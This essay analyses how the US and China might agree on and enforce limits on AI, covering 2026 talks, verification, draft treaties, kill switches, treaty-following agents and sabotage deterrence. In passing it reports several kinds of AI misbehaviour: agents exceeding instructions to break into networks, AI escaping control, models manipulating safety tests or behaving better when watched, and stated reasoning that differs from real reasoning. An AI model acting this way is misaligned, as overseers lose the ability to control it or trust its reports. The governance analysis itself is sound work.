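Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Even if four such rivals agree that they should go slower, each would have to trust the other three to do so, and the temptation to cheat is large. In the earlier game with an even chance of a winner within a year, four developers were already too many to cooperate without an enforcer. Any deal would also have to cover companies that did not join the call. And an agreement among competitors to delay their products might break antitrust law, so companies could need the government's approval even if they trusted one another.

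In November, Amodei described the law he wanted. Companies would have to assess their models' risks and accept outside testing, with independent evaluators working inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company with a much stronger model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The plan would openly give the government, before any damage occurs, the kind of power it used against his company in June without a clear legal basis.

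David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules in its favor. The suspicion is reasonable, because risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a small company about as much as a large one and so would burden newcomers more. Tyler Cowen's point about private police, that a group able to punish cheats can also keep out competitors, applies here too. Wagman accepts that it is fair to ask whether the safety warnings also serve the companies' competitive interests, but she thinks the events of September made the warnings much harder to dismiss.

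The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would hold back whichever company had just built the strongest model, and Anthropic often has one of the strongest. If the law's other duties began only at a high level of capability, they would barely affect a new company, but if the threshold were low, Sacks would be largely right. Regulatory capture is also a danger without a law, since companies that privately settle the terms of each release with officials have many chances to ask for favours.

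The waiting period has a different weakness, since it would bind only Americans. If a Chinese developer were six months behind, a 90-day wait would use up about half of the American lead, and several in a row could use up all of it. Wagman thinks the international part of Amodei's proposal is by far the hardest and may determine whether the other parts can work.

### Two accounts of one agreement

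The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks produced no major agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, and no second round followed for more than two years. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to resume talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Before the new talks began, both countries signed the Carolina Principles on emerging technologies, which the news site Domino Theory took as a sign of some common ground.

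China and the United States held talks on AI in September as part of their regular trade negotiations. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) gives the Chinese commerce ministry's account. On 20 September in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. He left American chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

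After Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which match closely, with a few differences.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
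| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said that the United States and China had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless in itself, but governments that can't agree on a name for the subject of their talks may also describe an incident differently.

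Berkowitz points out that nobody had explained which incidents would call for using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Both points were still unexplained in mid-November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Each government has some reason to use such a channel honestly. Suppose AI agents at an American company exceeded their instructions, as in the incident Amodei cited, and began breaking into Chinese networks. Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the American government, so Washington would benefit from warning it quickly. A government may be less willing to give a warning that would reveal a secret. If its unannounced military AI escaped its controls, for example, it would have to admit that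 the project existed, and might prefer to hope that nobody noticed.

Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend modelling AI talks on this arrangement. They conclude that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical out of them.

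Either side can also easily stop taking part in the same agreement. China cancelled meetings under it in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the American House of Representatives, and they did not resume until 2024. A telephone line is useful only if someone answers, and governments are most tempted to refuse calls during a crisis. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

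### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the leaders' next meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the same report.

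Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Pacific Rim economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The September texts had not mentioned such an agreement. Bessent then described it more narrowly, as a rule that no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

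The Chinese state news agency's account of the meeting, in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, contains neither version. In it, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more on AI security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's account, but it is a wish about AI in general rather than a commitment about its military use. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives a third version, in which the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails. The outlet is minor, and the phrase is too vague to show what the guardrails would forbid.

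This conversation may have been the promised November exchange. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, a list of testing practices or a working incident channel. Trump also spoke in Shenzhen against global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

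A pledge to keep people in charge of military decisions would be very hard to check from outside. Satellites can't show whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. But each government has its own reasons to keep the pledge, since no leader wants software to start a war. Those reasons alone could sustain it until one side came to believe that waiting for a human decision would make it lose a battle.

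The lack of public reports about the channel is weak evidence either way, because governments rarely publicise such warnings and the two sides could have exchanged several in private. The public record covers only about two months after the September agreement, and as far as outsiders can tell, neither government has had an irreversible lead within reach in that time. Their restraint so far is a poor guide to what either would do if it thought one more training run would put it permanently ahead.

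### Rules without a judge

The arrangement between Washington and Beijing performs only part of the first function that the Supreme Court and the federal government performed for Kansas and Nebraska, and none of the others.

| Arrangement | Rules | Judge | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| American government and AI companies in 2026 | Unpublished framework, plus export law that fits badly | Officials, with the courts as a possible check | The Commerce Department |
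| A company's own safety pledge | The company's policy, which it can rewrite | The company | None |
| Amodei's proposed law | A statute | The government, with help from outside testers | The government |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | A promise to talk and to set up a channel, with no published definition of an incident | None | None |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Human involvement in major operations, on the American account | None | None |

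Many specialists think the talks should stay modest for now. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend exchanging technical practices rather than negotiating arms control. The talks would cover cyber threats, misuse of AI in weapons and unreliable systems, and leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. With the failure in Geneva in mind, they want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts.

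Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has an institution that combines the skill to test AI models, authority over national security, knowledge of industrial policy, diplomatic experience and access to the top leaders. Without one, it argues, the talks could not lead to results enforceable in both countries. Washington could, for example, agree in good faith to share test results and then find that its voluntary framework did not require any company to provide them. Nebraska had a milder form of this problem when its legislature agreed to water limits that its local boards did not impose.

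### What each side could withhold

The United States and China can each hold back something the other needs. American rules limit which AI chips China can buy, and China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and in September 2026 the White House was still trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

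Neither government has tied these threats to its conduct on AI. Bessent kept chip controls out of the alert proposal, and the rare-earth dispute is part of the trade talks. Keeping these issues separate makes practical sense, because an incident channel that stopped working during every tariff dispute would be useless. But it also means there is no agreed penalty for breaching the AI agreement.

The United States also already imposes many of the penalties it could threaten. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, this time including overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A penalty already in force gives the other side no reason to behave unless the government offers to lift it in return for something. Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's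 H200, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them because they wanted to build their own. He thinks they are probably many years behind. If they succeed in building their own, the United States will lose its best means of punishing a breach without fighting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the large disputes that the summit left open.

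### A pact between governments that do not trust each other

Wagman, a Harvard fellow and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks a useful pact is possible anyway. She thinks the two governments can agree on preventing catastrophe, because neither would gain from losing control of AI that copies itself, builds its own successors, escapes oversight or helps someone make a biological weapon. She does not expect them to agree about privacy, censorship or military use.

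Under her pact, the two sides would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone, more skillful attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in computing use. When these signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than the safeguards against it, each side would slow or pause particular kinds of work, rather than follow a general speed limit. Because perfect verification is impossible, the pact would aim to make cheating easy enough to detect, and damaging enough to the cheater, that keeping the agreement was the better choice.

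The advance list is the most useful part of this idea, because neither the September texts nor the published accounts of Shenzhen define a violation. But most of Wagman's warning signs would appear first inside a laboratory, and many could be disputed. For example, a jump in computing use could come from a new training run or from a hundred million new customers. Kansas and Nebraska needed a court to decide whether groundwater counted as river water. An AI pact would raise similar questions every few months, with no court to settle them.

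A deeper objection is that Wagman assumes the two governments fear losing control of AI more than they fear each other. Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen suggest otherwise. He called Chinese models "dangerous" because attackers were using them, and described the American lead as the best defence. Berkowitz notes that Trump has said the main thing in the AI race is to beat China. Xi's calls for coordination may be sincere, but they would also suit a country that is behind, since a slowdown gives it time to catch up. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition, and so accepts that the competition will continue.

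If each side thinks the main danger is the other side's AI, a joint slowdown gives both much less of what they want. In the game-theory model, two governments that saw little common danger might put θ below 1, and then even a perfect enforcer would have no agreement worth enforcing. A serious accident could change these views quickly. Until then, the most likely agreements are those that help each side even if it regards the other as the enemy, such as warnings that prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack.

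If the two governments wanted Wagman's pact, they could stop a training run without a world police force. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market within days, and the Chinese government has at least as much power over companies in Hangzhou or Shenzhen. But neither government has a way to confirm that the other has ordered a stop, or a response short of war or a full trade war if it has not.

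## Proposals for enforcing an AI agreement without a dominant enforcer

Since 2023, researchers have designed several arrangements that might let rival powers check one another and respond to a breach without a world police force. The designs differ in who controls the force or the off switch, how many parties can block its use, and what happens if the strongest party breaks the agreement. Most work only if the parties can detect a breach in time.

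### What outsiders could confirm

Nobody can check a promise to develop AI responsibly, but a promise to keep every training run below a stated amount of computing is easier to check because large runs need thousands of specialised chips. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how governments could turn broad goals into checkable claims of this sort. It discusses verification through oversight by people such as auditors, through mathematical proof, and through infrastructure, meaning chips and data centres. The methods vary in maturity, and Shih and colleagues think finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing.

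The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That would be quick for arms control, but it may be too slow for the AI race.

States could eventually combine six largely independent checks. Security features inside AI chips could report what the chips were doing, and two sets of separate devices attached to the chips could confirm those reports. The other three would rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of the devices.

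Suppose, for illustration, that each check has a 30% chance of exposing a secret project in time to stop it. Six independent checks would expose it 88% of the time. If the project used chips that its government had never declared, the three chip-based checks would miss it, and the other three would expose it 66% of the time. In the earlier two-power game, with a prize worth ten times the value of cooperating, cooperation failed once cheating had more than an 8.5% chance of winning. If cheating would win 20% of the time without any checks, three checks would cut that to 6.9% and cooperation would survive, but two would cut it only to 9.8% and cooperation would fail. This assumes that the other side can halt a project once it finds it.

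Checks that rely on people are especially valuable because a state can hide a building more easily than it can silence everyone who works there. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection alongside software and hardware methods. It also warns that the self-reporting that EU, US and Chinese rules require of AI developers does not replace outside verification.

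### Inspections that reveal too much

An inspector who learns enough to confirm that a state is complying may also learn something an enemy could use. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see this trade-off between transparency and security as a main reason arms control is rare. A state will refuse inspections that expose its weaknesses, and its rival will refuse an agreement whose inspections show too little. If no level of inspection satisfies both, they will not reach an agreement, even if both would have kept it.

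AI data centres are awkward to inspect because the same building may train new models, serve millions of customers and help plan military operations. Inspectors might see trade secrets worth billions of dollars, and a rival could use a list of the buildings to choose targets. The Soviet Union had a similar worry about the survey of uranium deposits proposed in the Baruch Plan.

Cryptography may ease the problem. An article on Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct without revealing anything else. Washington and Beijing could agree on a program that adds up the computing used in each training run and reports only whether any run exceeded the limit. Chinese operators would run it on their own records and send Washington the answer with a proof, and American operators would do the same for Beijing.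 Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an essay on a Tsinghua University website, likewise points out that a developer can prove facts to outsiders without revealing a model's weights or data. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a newsletter post, recommends agreeing on a narrow set of such claims and backing them up with intelligence, audits and whistleblowers.

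The backing is necessary because a proof covers only the records that go into it. It could show that the declared data centres had kept to the limit, but not that a government had declared all of them. The two sides would also need recording devices that neither suspected the other had rigged, and Shih and colleagues discuss how to do the research to develop them in a way both countries trust. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the current US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures.

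### A draft agreement with two vetoes

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks building superintelligence with present methods would likely cause human extinction. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary.

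The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some models had already exceeded by 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need permission. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored building. The treaty would also ban research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so after five years a run at the legal limit would achieve as much as one 243 times larger today. Inspectors would struggle to check the research ban, because a few people with ordinary computers can develop a new method. The draft relies on interviews with researchers, auditors inside high-risk organisations and asylum for whistleblowers.

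A technical body would track chips, inspect data centres and propose changes to the limits. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would supervise it. The Council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body. The body would have no force of its own and would pass everything it learned to both governments, which would also keep spying on each other.

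The draft gives each government one veto that helps enforcement and another that hinders it. Either government can stop a run between the two limits, because the run needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Either can also block a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site, because it needs the consent of both Council members. If Washington suspected a hidden data centre in China, Beijing could vote against the visit. The draft takes the idea of these inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a visit goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The equivalent here would be to inspect unless both members objected. The draft already limits challenge inspections to twenty a year in any one country, so neither government could use them to harass the other endlessly.

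Each Council member could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on a right to act alone for enforcement. Any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could take "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to destroying a data centre. The party should try sanctions first unless time is short, and it must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but that is probably the least reliable promise in the draft. A government whose data centre had been destroyed would judge for itself whether the attack was justified, and an attacker on the Council could veto any criticism.

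If the United States broke the agreement, China could protest, impose sanctions or attack, as it could without a treaty. The treaty would help China notice a breach sooner and would define in advance what counted as one. But China might not have much time to act, since Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that still had its chips could move quickly once it decided to cheat. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might extend that time to a decade or more, but would also end the ordinary uses of AI that the draft tries to preserve.

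The United States and China would act jointly as guarantor for smaller countries, and could amend the agreement without anyone else's vote. A country that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still be attacked afterwards if it worked towards superintelligence. In de Figueiredo and Weingast's model this would be a very high exit cost, but no one could impose it on the United States or China without risking a war. Scher and colleagues mention one remedy, kill switches that would let each of these two countries permanently shut down the other's clusters, but they left it out to keep the deterrent minimal.

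### An international project with a majority shareholder

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of allies build AGI together, rather than stop everyone from building it. William MacAskill, who has argued that the first AGI project might become a world government, models the plan on the satellite organisation Intelsat. He thinks many of the plan's specifics are wrong, but they are precise enough to work out who could stop whom.

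The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be based on ownership. The United States would own 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other members, including companies, though companies would have no votes. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project.

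| Decision | Rule | Could the United States do it alone? | Could the others do it without the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | More than half of the votes | Yes, with 52% | No, they have 48% |
| Major, such as the AI's goals, its release, or enforcement | Two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders | No | No |
| Decrypting the model | Six of the nine founders | No | Yes, if six of the other eight agree |

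To win a major decision, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote. All the other founders together would bring it to 67%, a third of a point above the threshold. The founders' rule would also require the support of at least five of them, so any four could block a decision. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could do so together, as could the four chip-making countries.

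These limits on American power are weaker than they look. Enforcement counts as a major decision, so the United States could veto any penalty against itself. The plan also does not specify how to count non-voting shares. If companies bought all of the 23% and only voting shares counted, the American share would rise to 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, enough to meet the two-thirds rule alone. The same would be true at the start if unsold shares did not count. The founders' rule would still stop the United States from acting alone, but the draft treaty attached to the plan omits that rule, along with the kill switches and the division of the model among the founders. Under the treaty as drafted, one country might be able to choose the AI's goals.

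The real Intelsat shows that a dominant member can accept limits on its power. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed support from other members holding another 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% after sixty days so that the Europeans could not block them indefinitely. In 1973 a renegotiated agreement capped the American share at 40%.

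The AGI plan also calls for renegotiation within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat when other countries were becoming able to build their own satellites, and controlling the network would never have let it rule them. By contrast, an AGI project's strongest member would be renegotiating when it least needed the others. The founders would therefore have to secure their protection beforehand, which is the purpose of the kill switches.

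Half of the project's computing would be in the United States, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The switches are meant to guard against an American government that seizes the buildings once AGI exists. A switch that sends a "stop" command over a network would be useless, because soldiers could cut the cable first. A better design would require each chip to receive a new signed permission every few hours, so that cutting the cable would stop the chips. The government would then have to remove these locks or replace the chips. Nobody knows how long the locks would hold out against a state that had the hardware and its best engineers working on it.

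Dividing the encrypted model among the founders helps only while the model is not running. Chips need the weights in usable form to run it, so a raid on a working data centre might capture the weights unless the chips erased their memory when tampered with. American employees of the companies that built the model would also know how to build another. The switches would therefore be more likely to delay a seizure than to defeat one. During the delay, the Netherlands and Japan could stop supplying chip-making machines. A government might also hesitate to seize a data centre if it expected to capture disabled chips. A delay of a few months would make little difference if the AI could already design and run its own chip factories.

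Giving every founder a switch also risks unjustified shutdowns. If each of the nine had a 1% chance a year of using its switch wrongly, through error, blackmail or hacking, the project would face an 8.6% chance of an unjustified shutdown each year. Countries outside the project would have no switch, so nothing would back the project's promise to respect their sovereignty.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

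*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal paper from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that governments could break treaties more easily if loyal AI agents replaced officials who might refuse or talk to the press. The agents would have no careers to protect and no fear of prosecution. The paper cites experiments in which machines complied much more often than humans when people asked them to cheat.

The proposed remedy is to build agents that follow their government's instructions unless that would break a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply and compare possible readings of them. If the text was unclear, it could consult an arbitration body's rulings, and it would refuse if the risk of a breach was too high. For example, a Chinese or American agent managing shipments might refuse to send chips to an undeclared data centre.

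AI systems are already fairly good at parts of this. In 2025, judges in an international law competition gave AI-written briefs average to superior marks without knowing who wrote them, although they found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. The paper also describes an experiment by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, in which language models could explain the correct method for identifying customary international law but, when pressed about their own answers, turned out not to have used it. A rival therefore could not be sure that an agent's stated reasons were its real ones.

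Some models also behave better when they detect a test, so an agent might pass every inspection and still break the treaty afterwards. Even a perfect agent could not stop its owner from running a different one, a worry the blogger Bayesian Investor raised about agents that read each other's code. The owner can shut the agent down, and the strongest party could defect by retraining its agents or giving their job to human officials.

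Treaty-following agents therefore still require verification, but they could make it less intrusive. Without them, a rival would need to know what a government had asked its AI to do. If both sides had approved the agents in advance, the rival would need to know only that the approved software was running on the declared chips, which the devices in the six-part scheme might one day confirm. The agents would be most useful where both governments want to comply but fear that their own AI systems might break the agreement.

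### A permanent enforcer

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) goes further, describing how governments that disagree about a great deal could agree on a compromise, build AI systems to embody it, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. No government would then have to trust another's later intentions. If it worked, this would solve the commitment problem in a way that neither Hobbes nor Locke considered, because the founders would choose the guarantor's motives.

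The report argues that such a body could stay faithful to its purpose for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. AI systems do not age or die, and their makers could store exact copies of them in many places. The body could reset systems to an earlier state, test them in simulated crises and study their internal workings for signs of disloyalty. It could also put hard decisions to many copies with slightly different experience and follow the majority. If five copies each had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong about 0.1% of the time.

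These safeguards protect against random drift, but not against a flaw that all the copies share. If a member had secretly trained a loyalty to itself into the original system, every copy would vote for that member. Before handing over its weapons, each government would have to be certain that this had not happened. Developers also do not yet know how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals they choose. The report argues that alignment is probably achievable with enough time and effort, and that stable institutions would then be feasible.

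After the handover, nobody could correct a mistake by force. The argument for long-term stability assumes that the institution has uncontested economic and military dominance and could, if necessary, assign one AI to watch each person. Anyone who discovered that the original compromise was unjust, or that it dealt badly with something its drafters had not foreseen, would have to persuade the enforcer. The report lists locking in bad values as a possible existential catastrophe.

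It suggests two ways to limit the damage. The founders could make the institution resist every change except those that come from an approved source, such as a democratic vote. They could also lengthen its term gradually, starting with a few decades. Both are sensible, but each brings back part of the original problem. A vote can change the enforcer only if the enforcer counts it honestly, and governments that expect the arrangement to end in thirty years may start preparing for a fight after twenty-five. Such a body can guarantee less if its founders can correct it more easily. A narrower mandate, such as enforcing only limits on training runs, would be safer, but enforcing even those limits against a great power would take a great deal of force.

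### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state seemed close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and cyberattacks, then damage power stations or supplies, and finally fire missiles at data centres. The three authors expect something like this to develop without a treaty, because data centres are large, visible and fragile. Governments could make it more stable by stating their limits in advance, building data centres far from cities and perhaps agreeing on shared off switches for the most dangerous projects.

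This arrangement needs no common enforcer because any state with the means can act, and nobody has a veto. It could also work against the strongest party, at least until that party gained an irreversible lead. Critics have several doubts.

Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, which a submarine can deliver even if its home country is in ruins. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so the saboteur must know how close the rival is to succeeding. As algorithms improve, smaller and less visible clusters can do dangerous work, and developers can spread training across several sites. A state that feared sabotage would also have reason to hide its best project or put it underground.

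A state that relies on spies to decide when to sabotage a rival's AI project is likely to make mistakes. Suppose that a dangerous project is under way in 2% of years, and that spies detect it 80% of the time but raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. Only about a quarter of alarms would be correct, so a state that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a harmless project, possibly in a country with nuclear weapons. A false alarm does much less harm if the first response is a question or an inspection, which is an argument for combining deterrence with an agreement. Governments could then save sabotage for a state that refused to explain itself.

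Sabotage also only delays a state's AI development. The state can rebuild a data centre and would probably defend the new one better. If its leaders believed AI would determine the future, an attack might convince them to race harder.

### How many states should hold the switch

A "multi-sovereign" version of this strategy tries to correct these weaknesses by adding an international authority over computing power. The authority would gather most advanced chips in a few monitored sites, develop AI there and supply it to members for approved uses. It could punish a violator by cutting off access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. Members would also hold remote off switches, which about 30% of them could use together without the authority's consent. If both methods failed, states with missiles could attack the sites, which would be placed in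 remote areas with this in mind.

An authority that owned most of the world's advanced chips would be far too strong for its members to defeat in a fight, so the plan depends on their being able to disable it if it is to pass the earlier test for a safe enforcer. That might work if the switches were reliable, but the authority would employ the people who maintained them, and only a few countries could carry out the final threat, which is to fire missiles.

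| Proposal | Who holds the force or the switch | Who can block its use | If the strongest party defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Individual states, chiefly the United States and China | Either can block an inspection or a finding; nobody can block a strike | The other must act, probably alone |
| Intelsat for AGI | The founders' leaders hold switches; host countries hold the buildings | The United States can block formal penalties | Switches may delay a seizure |
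| Treaty-following agents | Whoever runs the agents | The owner | It replaces or retrains its agents |
| AI-run enforcement body | The body itself | Nobody, unless its design includes a vote | The body overpowers it |
| Threatened sabotage | Every state able to attack | Nobody | Rivals attack, if they notice in time |
| Sabotage with a compute authority | The authority, its members and the missile powers | More than 70% of members can block the shared switch | Members switch off its chips or attack |

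Any shared switch, including the one with the 30% rule, must balance the risk of abuse against the risk of obstruction. Suppose that *n* states hold keys and a shutdown needs *k* of them. Any *k* states can then abuse the switch, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can prevent its use. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so a rule that makes abuse harder makes obstruction easier by the same amount. With twenty members and a 30% rule, six could shut down an innocent project, and fifteen would have to refuse a shutdown to protect a guilty one. In MacAskill's project, if one leader's switch were enough, a single leader could misuse it, but all nine would have to hold back for a dangerous system to keep running.

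With only two key holders, a shutdown must require either one key or both. If it requires one, each government can shut down the other's AI whenever it likes. If it requires both, a violator can block the shutdown by refusing to turn its key. The draft agreement combines these rules, requiring both governments to agree to an inspection but letting either launch an attack alone.

If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea held keys alongside the United States and China, and a shutdown needed three of the five, neither great power could block a shutdown alone or impose one with only one ally. Washington and Beijing would dislike giving three smaller countries that power. The three already have some of it, though, because both great powers depend on them for memory chips or for the machines and materials used to make advanced chips. Formal keys would set agreed conditions for using that leverage.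 The three countries would have to receive their keys while the dependence lasts, and China is working to end its own.
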